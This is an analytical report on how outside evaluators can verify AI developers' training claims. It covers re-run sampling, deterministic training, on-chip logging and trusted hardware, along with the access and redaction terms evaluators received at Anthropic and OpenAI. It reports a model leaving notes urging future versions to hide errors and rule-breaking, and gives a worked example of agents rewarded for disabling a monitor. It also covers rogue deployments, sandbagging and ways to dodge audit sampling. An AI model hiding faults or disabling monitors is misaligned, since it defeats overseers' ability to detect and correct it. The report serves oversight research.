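Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. The seed depends on a dataset that exists before training, but in reinforcement learning the model produces the episodes during training. Claims about grading the chain of thought are mostly about this stage.

An evaluator could re-run individual weight updates from stored episodes and compare the results with the recorded weights. If someone had later deleted an embarrassing passage from the stored reasoning, or changed a reward, the re-run would produce different weights. But a batch may contain thousands of episodes, so editing one could change the weights by less than the comparison's margin of error.

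Re-running the update can't show what a grader read, because only the grader's score enters the calculation. Two graders that give every episode the same score will produce identical weights, even if only one of them sees the reasoning. An evaluator checking the chain-of-thought claim therefore also needs the graders' inputs, preferably with hashes from the time of training.

### How many segments to re-run

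Re-running every segment would cost as much as the original training, so the verifier has to take a sample. If *m* of *N* segments are false and the verifier re-runs *k* of them at random, the probability of selecting at least one false segment is:

1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* segments from *N*, and C(*N* − *m*, *k*) is the number of ways that miss all the false ones. For a run divided into 1,000 segments:

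| False segments | Chance of selecting one in 50 re-runs | Chance in 200 re-runs | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 950 |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | 258 |
| 50 | 93% | Over 99.9% | 57 |

If the segments are equally long, 50 re-runs use 5% of the original training compute. That many re-runs would probably catch a developer that had falsified a twentieth of its record. They would probably miss a single false segment, though, and a brief round of training on selected reasoning might fit within one.

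The developer must commit to the whole record before the verifier chooses which segments to re-run, for example by sending a hash of every checkpoint and batch. A developer that knew the choice in advance would need only 50 genuine segments and could invent the other 950. For the same reason, the verifier shouldn't re-run only the segments with the largest weight changes, since a developer could predict which segments would go unchecked. The formula also assumes that the verifier will recognise a false segment when re-running it, but it may not if the falsehood is small and the tolerance is wide.

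### Exact re-runs and certificates

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that the company Gensyn trained so that anyone can repeat any step of its pretraining and get exactly the same bits, which removes the need for a tolerance when checking that run. The software makes every machine add numbers in the same order, round in the same way and draw the same random numbers. It also feeds in the data in an order that doesn't depend on how many chips the cluster has. An auditor with one ordinary graphics card can repeat a step that ran on 48 data-centre chips.

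Gensyn published the data and code for a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens, along with a hash for every training step and a checkpoint for every hundred steps. No single auditor could feasibly repeat all 80,957 steps, so the company wants many people to check a few each. The level of assurance will depend on how many people do these checks.

Donaghy and colleagues put the slowdown from exactness at about five times relative to optimised standard software, excluding hashing. With hashing at every step, as in the real run, their figures imply a slowdown of about 6.7 times. They expect to eliminate most of the time that hashing adds. Even a twofold slowdown would be hard to accept for a frontier run, though a developer might tolerate it for a short fine-tuning run that matters to a disputed claim.

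Liu and Sharma's method gives less certainty but adds much less overhead. At every update, their software records hashes of the data batch and compact fingerprints of the model's state before and after. It signs these and adds them to an append-only chain, then repeats a random 1% of the updates to check them. For a model with 2 billion parameters on two chips, this made training at most 19% slower and increased memory use by at most 11%. The verifier can also check that the final model's weights match the chain, which makes it harder to pair a clean record with a different model.

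If each update has a 1% chance of being checked, and a check always recognises a false update, a developer that makes one false update has a 99% chance of escaping detection. The chance of detection reaches 95% only after 299 false updates. The fast version of the method also relies on a signing program that runs on the developer's machines and is disguised to make it hard to analyse. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy or alter this program. That may be reasonable for an academic leaderboard, which is one of the uses they have in mind, but a frontier developer has complete control of its machines and many skilled engineers.

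Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid that assumption by letting a developer prove mathematically, without revealing the data, that it ran a computation correctly. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies them to fine-tuning, and publishes commitments to the dataset, the starting weights and the run's manifest along with the proofs. Liu and Sharma consider such methods usually too slow for training at scale. They cite one that takes a little under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

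### Chips that record what they trained

Every method so far starts from a run that the developer has declared. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to find large runs that a developer has not declared. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory, or a hash of them. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their snapshots and ask the developer for the matching transcripts. They would re-run parts of the training to check that each transcript leads to the snapshot. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could keep a secret stock of chips.

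If an undeclared run used 1,000 of the 20,000 chips in the earlier example, inspecting 59 random chips would give a 95% chance of finding one that took part, assuming each had saved a snapshot during the run. For the same chance of detecting a fine-tuning run on 64 chips, inspectors would need to examine more than 900. If that run lasted only two days, the chips might not have saved a snapshot.

Shavit presents this as a high-level design with unsolved problems. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold by 2023 might lack the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to find or upgrade them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates on-chip logging as moderately feasible and one to five years away as of June 2025. It also suggests re-running parts of a training run in a data centre that both sides trust, which could verify almost any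 property of the run, including its data and settings.

### Questioning records without holding them

A developer may refuse to let its training data leave its servers but agree to run an evaluator's search on the data there. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes how this was demonstrated with EleutherAI, a research group that hosted a private dataset of over 200,000 documents. The evaluator received mock data with the same structure as the real data but none of its contents. They wrote a search for three fairly harmless biological agents, tested it on the mock data and submitted the code. EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it on the real data, inspected the results and released a summary.

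The search flagged about 60 documents. It found 79% of the known documents about one bacterium, but only 60% and 57% of those about the two viruses. Most of the documents it flagged for the viruses were irrelevant. OpenMined used a simple keyword method because it was testing the access procedure, and any Python program could replace that method. In a training review, for example, the program could count grader inputs that contain text from the matching chain of thought.

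This arrangement would give limited reassurance to an evaluator who doesn't trust the developer, because the developer sees exactly what the evaluator is looking for and can withhold the answer. The developer could also run the search on a different dataset. OpenMined left it to future work to prove that a query had run as specified on the promised data.

Trusted hardware could supply part of that proof. Some processors have a sealed region of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip signs a hash of the program running there, so an outsider can confirm which program it is. The evaluator and developer could agree on a program that searches the graders' inputs and releases only a count. The developer would then supply the inputs encrypted, and neither side could secretly substitute another program.

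The signature shows which program ran, but not whether the developer gave it the right files. To check that, the program would need to hash the files and compare them with hashes that an outsider has held since training. Even then, it couldn't find grader inputs that the developer never hashed. Flaws in the hardware could also undermine the result. And if the program uses a publicly available language model to recognise summaries of the reasoning, the developer can test its own copy to find out which summaries the model misses.

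### Use on frontier training runs

No developer is publicly known to have used proof-of-learning, Choi and colleagues' tests, on-chip weight logging or a trusted-hardware check to verify a claim about a frontier training run. OpenMined assembled its dataset for the demonstration from public sources and material supplied by the UK's AI Safety Institute. Gensyn's model went through a complete public pretraining run, but it is small and was trained on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. The run also had no reinforcement learning stage to check.

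Developers don't have to wait for this research to adopt the simpler measures. A developer could start hashing its configurations, grader inputs and stored episodes now and give the hashes to an embedded evaluator each day. It has to do this while a run is under way, because a hash made in December can't show that nobody edited a file from June before then.

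## What developers have allowed and what evaluators may publish

Evaluators can use the procedures described so far only on records that a developer agrees to show them. Since late 2025, several developers have shown outsiders much more of their internal material, but mainly for reviews of what their models can do, how staff use them and how well monitoring works. Few of these reviews tested claims about training. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report covered such claims, but METR had to rely mostly on the company's own answers.

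The table lists access that evaluators have used and omits access that developers have only announced. It also omits the Hugging Face investigation, whose scope excluded training.

| Developer and date | Evaluator | Access used | Training claim tested | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August to October 2025 | METR | Internal documents, written answers, one staff interview | Several assumptions about training, through Anthropic's answers | METR published its own review |
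| Anthropic, review published May 2026 | METR | The February risk report, including a survey of 16 staff | None found | METR published a critical review |
| Anthropic, August to October 2026 | METR | Internal data, a private risk report, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews | Whether faster growth in training compute explained faster progress | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose this and say whether it mattered |
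| OpenAI, summary published October 2025 | METR | OpenAI's methods for its open-weight model, gpt-oss | None found | METR published a summary |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | METR | Two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, raw chains of thought, written answers | None found | OpenAI had to approve METR's post |
| OpenAI, July to August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research | Code, documentation, some technical staff | None; the subject was monitoring | Broad summary only, with redactions that the evaluators could not disclose |
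| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | METR | Internal models with raw chains of thought; information on capabilities, AI use and monitoring | None found | Each company approved the release of its own non-public information, but not the report |
| xAI | METR | Access and tokens | None on METR's list | None found |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen), 2025 | METR | Models only | None on METR's list | No company involvement |

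### METR's reviews of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the work of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk of its models automating research and development was therefore very low. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. METR pointed out that the company instead relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members.

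In May, METR (2026) published its judgement that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Most of these weaknesses are visible in the report's argument, so METR didn't need secret records to find them.

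For the next report, in August, Anthropic also gave METR a private version and extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

METR could also compare the two versions, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), reports that Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2, while privately it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said a higher figure was plausible.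 METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The public statement was arguably true, but it gave readers a firmer impression than Anthropic's own staff had. An evaluator could make the same comparison for a training claim by asking for the internal drafts of a system card. If "no grader we know of read the reasoning" in a draft became "no grader read the reasoning" in the published card, the evaluator would know, without opening any logs, that an important qualification had been removed.

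### Outside reviews at OpenAI before November 2026

OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these tests covered long-horizon autonomy, scheming, deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. Such tests show how a model behaves before release. The testers can query a checkpoint, but they don't receive the configurations, episodes or rewards that produced it.

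METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It published a summary in October 2025, according to its *Featured Research* list. A reviewer can judge from a description whether an experiment was well designed, but needs the run's records to confirm that staff carried it out as described.

The terms were tighter when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR had access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version through OpenAI's interface, and could see the raw chains of thought from both. It also received updated answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post (METR, 2026).

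Evaluators had much deeper access from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions on their own authority, though they said they expected more transparency in future.

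This exercise shows that OpenAI can let outsiders read internal code under supervision. A similar arrangement would work for reviewing grader code, but the evaluators would also need stored episodes and a list of runs.

### Google, Meta and METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, was the main inside review for Google and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also took part. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust.

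Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

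METR's summary doesn't mention training code, reward records or checkpoints from the middle of a run. The exercise therefore gives little support to any claim by Google or Meta about how they trained their models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a May 2026 assessment of Meta's Muse Spark. That assessment also tested the model's behaviour, covering sabotage, deliberate underperformance and awareness of tests.

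The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent them a courtesy draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. But any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so the report would name the same four companies even if a fifth had withdrawn after a bad result.

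METR also mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### xAI and the Chinese developers

METR thanks xAI for access and tokens, but the list of models METR has tested since 2023, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, includes no xAI model. METR tested DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and a later group of DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, all without the companies' involvement. These entries cover METR's work and don't rule out private reviews or work by other evaluators.

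Published weights don't make up for missing training records, since they can't show whether a grader read the reasoning.

### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access comparable to its own staff's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

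Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic worries that details of its architecture could leak through evaluators who also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share those details, after internal approval, if the stakes justify it. The METR team works separately so that METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see its work.

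The exclusion of architecture shouldn't prevent METR from checking whether a grader read the chain of thought, since the answer lies in code and grader inputs. It matters more for claims about compute. A common estimate of the number of operations in a training run is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

An evaluator who can't see the number of weights can't use this formula. They can instead use chip-hours from the cluster's job records, which requires no knowledge of the model's design.

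Anthropic also announced three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter of the August risk report on chemical and biological weapons.
- In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can challenge these publicly.
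- The highest tier combines employee-like access with similar publication rights. METR is in this tier.

These tiers combine questions that other classifications of access separate. Casper and colleagues' categories, from black-box queries to "outside-the-box" information, describe what an evaluator can examine but do not cover publication. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels describe how confident readers can be in the result. An evaluator might read every grader input but have no right to publish, or might be free to publish after seeing only a policy document. To judge a training claim, readers need to know which records the evaluator saw, which runs those records covered, and who controlled the report.

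The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard gives evaluators a shared way to document such conditions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, plans to use it when reporting on its work at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's November pilots

OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations on 16 November. In the passage quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it says that evaluators receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. The access varies considerably between the four:

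| Evaluator | Subject | Access promised | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Code, datasets, episodes with rewards, checkpoints, intervention records, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test episodes, monitoring records | None found |
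| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, transcripts, selected tests, safety documents | Editorial control, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing models' internal states | Internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

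Within its agreed access, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, which could mean examining one important run thoroughly. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. METR said then that independent experiments would ideally involve access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including training code, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes. OpenAI and METR also plan a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, but had not agreed on its scope when OpenAI announced the pilots.

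Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI were due to begin in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff can request more access during the pilot and will report what they asked for and what OpenAI declined. Reporting refusals is useful because readers can see where to be careful. For example, a favourable statement about training would carry less weight if the evaluator had been refused grader inputs. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027.

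### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's pilot is the one most directly concerned with training. As Mowshowitz quotes the announcement, Apollo will assess four claims in two stages:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

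Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining questions. Subversion here means a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment, or the controls on them. OpenAI has already reported a case that seems relevant. According to UA.News, GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from the user.

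The claim about training is that it did not reward bad behaviour, which could be true even if the model sometimes behaved badly. Apollo is due to receive the relevant code and datasets, results from reinforcement learning runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and permission to query intermediate checkpoints. The most direct test would combine the episodes from those runs with their rewards.

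Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task. In two of them it switches off a monitor, and both earn a reward of 1. Of the other six, three earn 1 and three earn 0. The average reward is 5/8, or 0.625. If the algorithm compares each attempt with its group's average, the two attempts that switched off the monitor each have an advantage of +0.375, while the other six average −0.125. Training on this group makes switching off the monitor more likely, even if the grader has no information about the monitor.

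Apollo would need to make this comparison within each task. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with an average reward of 0.2, and half are easy, with an average of 0.9. If subversion happens only on hard tasks and earns 0.4 there, training encouraged it, because 0.4 is twice the average for those tasks. Comparing 0.4 with the overall average of 0.55 would wrongly suggest that training discouraged it.

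Stored episodes alone can't show whether the graders would have rewarded subversive behaviour, because the model may never have tried it. Apollo could write some subversive attempts, or get a checkpoint to produce them, and run them through the original graders. If an attempt that deletes a log gets the full score because the program passes its tests, the incentive existed whether or not the model found it. OpenAI has promised the tools and compute for independent testing, which might make this possible.

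Comparing checkpoints can help show whether an incentive had an effect. If notes to future versions appear in 0.1% of attempts at one checkpoint and 2% at a later one, Apollo could look for rewarded examples in the training episodes between the two. It could then check the intervention records to see whether OpenAI noticed and what it changed. Penalising the notes might teach the model to stop leaving them, or to write them less openly.

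Much of the evidence on the first three claims will be in the models' reasoning, so Apollo has good reason to check early whether graders could read the chain of thought.

OpenAI limits access to agreed claims, models and periods, and can withhold records for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is valuable but hard to check, since a grader prompt may be both embarrassing and a trade secret. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that Apollo must go through OpenAI to follow up on confidential information.

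A favourable report could support the claim about training for the models and periods that Apollo examined. To support the claim for a model's whole history, Apollo would need to trace earlier models whose outputs OpenAI used for fine-tuning and confirm that the list of runs was complete. Apollo has said it will state which questions it couldn't assess, so readers should be able to tell whether it did both.

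### Negotiations over what evaluators may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to an October Reuters report summarised by NDTV. The companies were concerned that findings could reveal trade secrets. A source told Reuters that disputes arise because information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. CNA reports a worry that evaluators who have worked inside one company might take its secrets to a rival.

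METR responded on 14 October with its own proposal, which asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It could require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR could publicly question them without revealing the redacted text. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations.

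These terms are much better for readers than the approval OpenAI required in June. But according to Clubic, Anthropic gives details of training and computing power as examples of commercial secrets. So METR might be free to publish the conclusion that a training claim was false but have to redact most of the evidence.

A more serious restriction in OpenAI's terms with Transluce bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. Transluce couldn't tell the public about even a serious fault in a grader used to train such a model. This matters because internal models can cause harm outside the company, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear Transluce's complaints about access and redactions. This lets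 Transluce go around OpenAI's management, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

### How disclosing redactions helps

Suppose a developer claims that no grader read the model's reasoning during training, and an evaluator examines ten training runs and finds that a grader did in two of them. The developer redacts everything about those two because the environments are secret. If the evaluator can't mention the redactions, the public report will cover only the other eight runs, and readers will conclude that the claim was true.

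If the evaluator may say only that the developer redacted some text, readers know to be cautious but can't tell whether the missing text matters. Letting the evaluator say "Our conclusion depends significantly on redacted evidence" helps much more. It would be best to let the evaluator publish the conclusion itself, such as "A grader read the reasoning in two of the ten runs. We can't describe the environments." This reveals almost nothing useful to a competitor.

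A right to disclose redactions also helps readers when the redactions did not affect the evaluator's conclusions. If METR is free to say that redactions affected its conclusions and states that they did not, readers can take the published evidence as a fair summary. If an evaluator without that right says nothing about redactions, readers can't tell whether they affected its conclusions.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

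METR tested this approach when it spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it.

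METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with this disclosure and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. It adds that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing sensitive information.

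The report still included an estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The report also revealed that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, which an outsider could not have learned by testing the public models.

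METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Evaluators can check this kind of quantitative claim against internal records, and the finding rules out an explanation that many outsiders might have thought likely.

Readers can't retrace METR's reasoning on the hardest questions. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR reported no clear sign of bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, but readers can't judge how hard it looked or what it would have counted as a clear sign.

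Some of the visible evidence is also weak. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gathered these figures through informal Slack polls and interviews, although in May it had criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey. Individual productivity and overall research progress are different quantities, but the gap between 12 and 1.9 is a reason not to give the larger figure much weight.

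Two points give readers some reason to trust METR's judgement of the material it couldn't publish, though neither can replace the evidence itself. METR rejected Anthropic's argument in May and said in November that the company's public report understated the acceleration, so it was evidently willing to publish unwelcome conclusions. Mowshowitz also says that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read their own expectations into ambiguous data.

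Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check, but said that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also said the assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and had begun well before it, so it should not be read as their first result.

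McCandlish's argument is fairly strong for evidence about how to speed up research, because a detailed explanation would amount to instructions. It is weaker for many training claims, because a competitor gains very little from learning that none of the grader inputs searched contained reasoning, or that 8% did. A developer would need a different reason to redact such a figure.

### Whether OpenAI's terms match Altman's pledge

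On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Critics say the November pilots fall well short of that pledge, and Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He wrote that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer.

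Mowshowitz pointed to the pilots' short length and evaluators' lack of access to Slack. He also noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what evaluators can investigate and sets different terms for each. Nathan Calvin called METR's scope extremely narrow but thought the projects were a reasonable first step.

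OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, Lama Ahmad, replied that the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI also says it developed its procedures with input from the evaluators. It presented the pilots as support for its commitments under the White House accord that AI companies signed in September. The accord's standard, independent assessment of safety controls, is much looser than employee-level access.

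To check a narrow claim about training, an evaluator may not need to see everything an employee can. Apollo could learn more about training incentives from a million episodes with their rewards than from a year of Slack messages. Broad access matters more for checking that the records are complete, because an evaluator who receives only the agreed records may never find a training run that the developer didn't list.

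### Payment and commercial ties

On 18 September, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would provide embedded evaluators through Faculty, its specialist AI business. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly.

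The same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said that frontier AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with those companies, and that their pay should not depend on their findings. Accenture would struggle to meet the condition on commercial business because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership from December 2025 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). An evaluator in that position could lose much more than an evaluation contract if it published a damaging report.

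Anthropic said it funded the work directly because it was important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It also acknowledged that the standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting are not settled. This explanation covers the payment for the evaluation but not the joint business. Clubic reports that Anthropic itself requires embedded evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company.

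The concern also applies to Goodfire, though less strongly. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thought Goodfire's work looked much like a contractor's because it is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Its findings could help OpenAI train better models without giving outsiders much assurance about past training.

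Transluce and METR accept no payment from developers for their assessments, though OpenAI covers Transluce's compute and companies give METR access and tokens. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

An evaluator can also depend on a developer for access. METR said in its Frontier Risk Report that its need for good working relationships had influenced its decision to offer companies a silent exit and how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and few evaluators are this open about such pressures. But even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer has a reason to avoid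 unnecessary conflict if the developer can decline to invite it back.

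## What a review costs

The developer bears much of the cost of a review, even when the evaluator charges no fee. It usually supplies staff time, computing and a secure place to work. It also risks a delayed release or a leaked trade secret. The evaluator's costs are mostly salaries and its own security, which donors, governments or the developer may pay for.

### People and days

The working days in this table assume full-time work, with 20 working days a month and 220 a year.

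| Review | People | Length | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack | 3 | 6 days at OpenAI | 18 |
| METR's test of Anthropic's agent monitors | 1 | 3 weeks | 15 |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | 480 |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Not announced | 6 weeks | 30 per person |
| METR's team at Anthropic | 6 | Ongoing | 1,320 a year |

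The Hugging Face figure covers only time on OpenAI's premises. METR had planned a two-day visit, but the stay tripled in length, largely because the early datasets were incomplete. The three-week test, which METR published in March 2026, covered only some of Anthropic's monitors.

According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If we assume each costs $440,000 a year including overheads, $71 million would pay for 50 people for about three years.

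People are harder to find. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with frontier developers for staff. The six people at Anthropic already make up more than 12% of METR's full-time staff, so teams of the same size at four developers would take about half.

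Listed American companies have to disclose what they pay their financial auditors, and the largest banks pay tens of millions of dollars a year. METR's commitments for all its work are of roughly the same order of magnitude as one such bank's annual fee. Auditors' hours would allow a closer comparison, but companies don't generally have to publish them.

### Compute and model credits

OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators free API credits worth about $400,000, or roughly $22,000 for each of the 18 person-days they spent on site. If an evaluator costs $2,000 a day, the labour cost $36,000, about an eleventh of the value of the credits. Running the model probably cost OpenAI less than the price of the credits.

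Speed mattered as well as price. OpenAI first let the researchers process 40 million tokens a minute, then 180 million, and finally 400 million. If 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, searching them all 12 times would mean processing 78 billion tokens. That would take 32.5 hours at the lowest limit and a little over three hours at the highest. With only two days on site, the researchers would have little time at the lowest limit to correct a bad search and run it again.

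### The developer's staff, premises and release dates

METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who were still working on the company's own investigation. Other staff had to build datasets and raise the rate limits. OpenAI also reviewed the draft for confidential material. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR had to paraphrase some of the others.

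Some of this work takes less effort when repeated. Once a developer has a reliable list of runs and keeps its grader inputs in a searchable form, later evaluators can reuse both. The developer's engineers can also use them to find their own mistakes.

Developers usually provide the equipment. For Transluce's pilot, OpenAI will supply devices, infrastructure and temporary workspace. Transluce says OpenAI must also approve each member of the embedded team. Anthropic does much the same for METR's team, according to CNA.

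Delay could cost more than the rest of the review. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day, a one-week delay costs the developer $70 million in sales, although it may recover some of them later. Customers also have to wait. An evaluator can avoid most of the delay by starting during training, when a fault is also cheaper to fix. Reviewing the model after release causes no delay, but a bad result can no longer prevent the release.

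### Leaks

Developers also have to consider what evaluators might reveal, by accident or on purpose. Suppose a developer thinks a review has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking a training method worth $500 million, an expected loss of $2.5 million. If making evaluators work on company devices reduces the chance to 1 in 2,000, the expected loss falls to $250,000, so the precaution would be worth up to $2.25 million.

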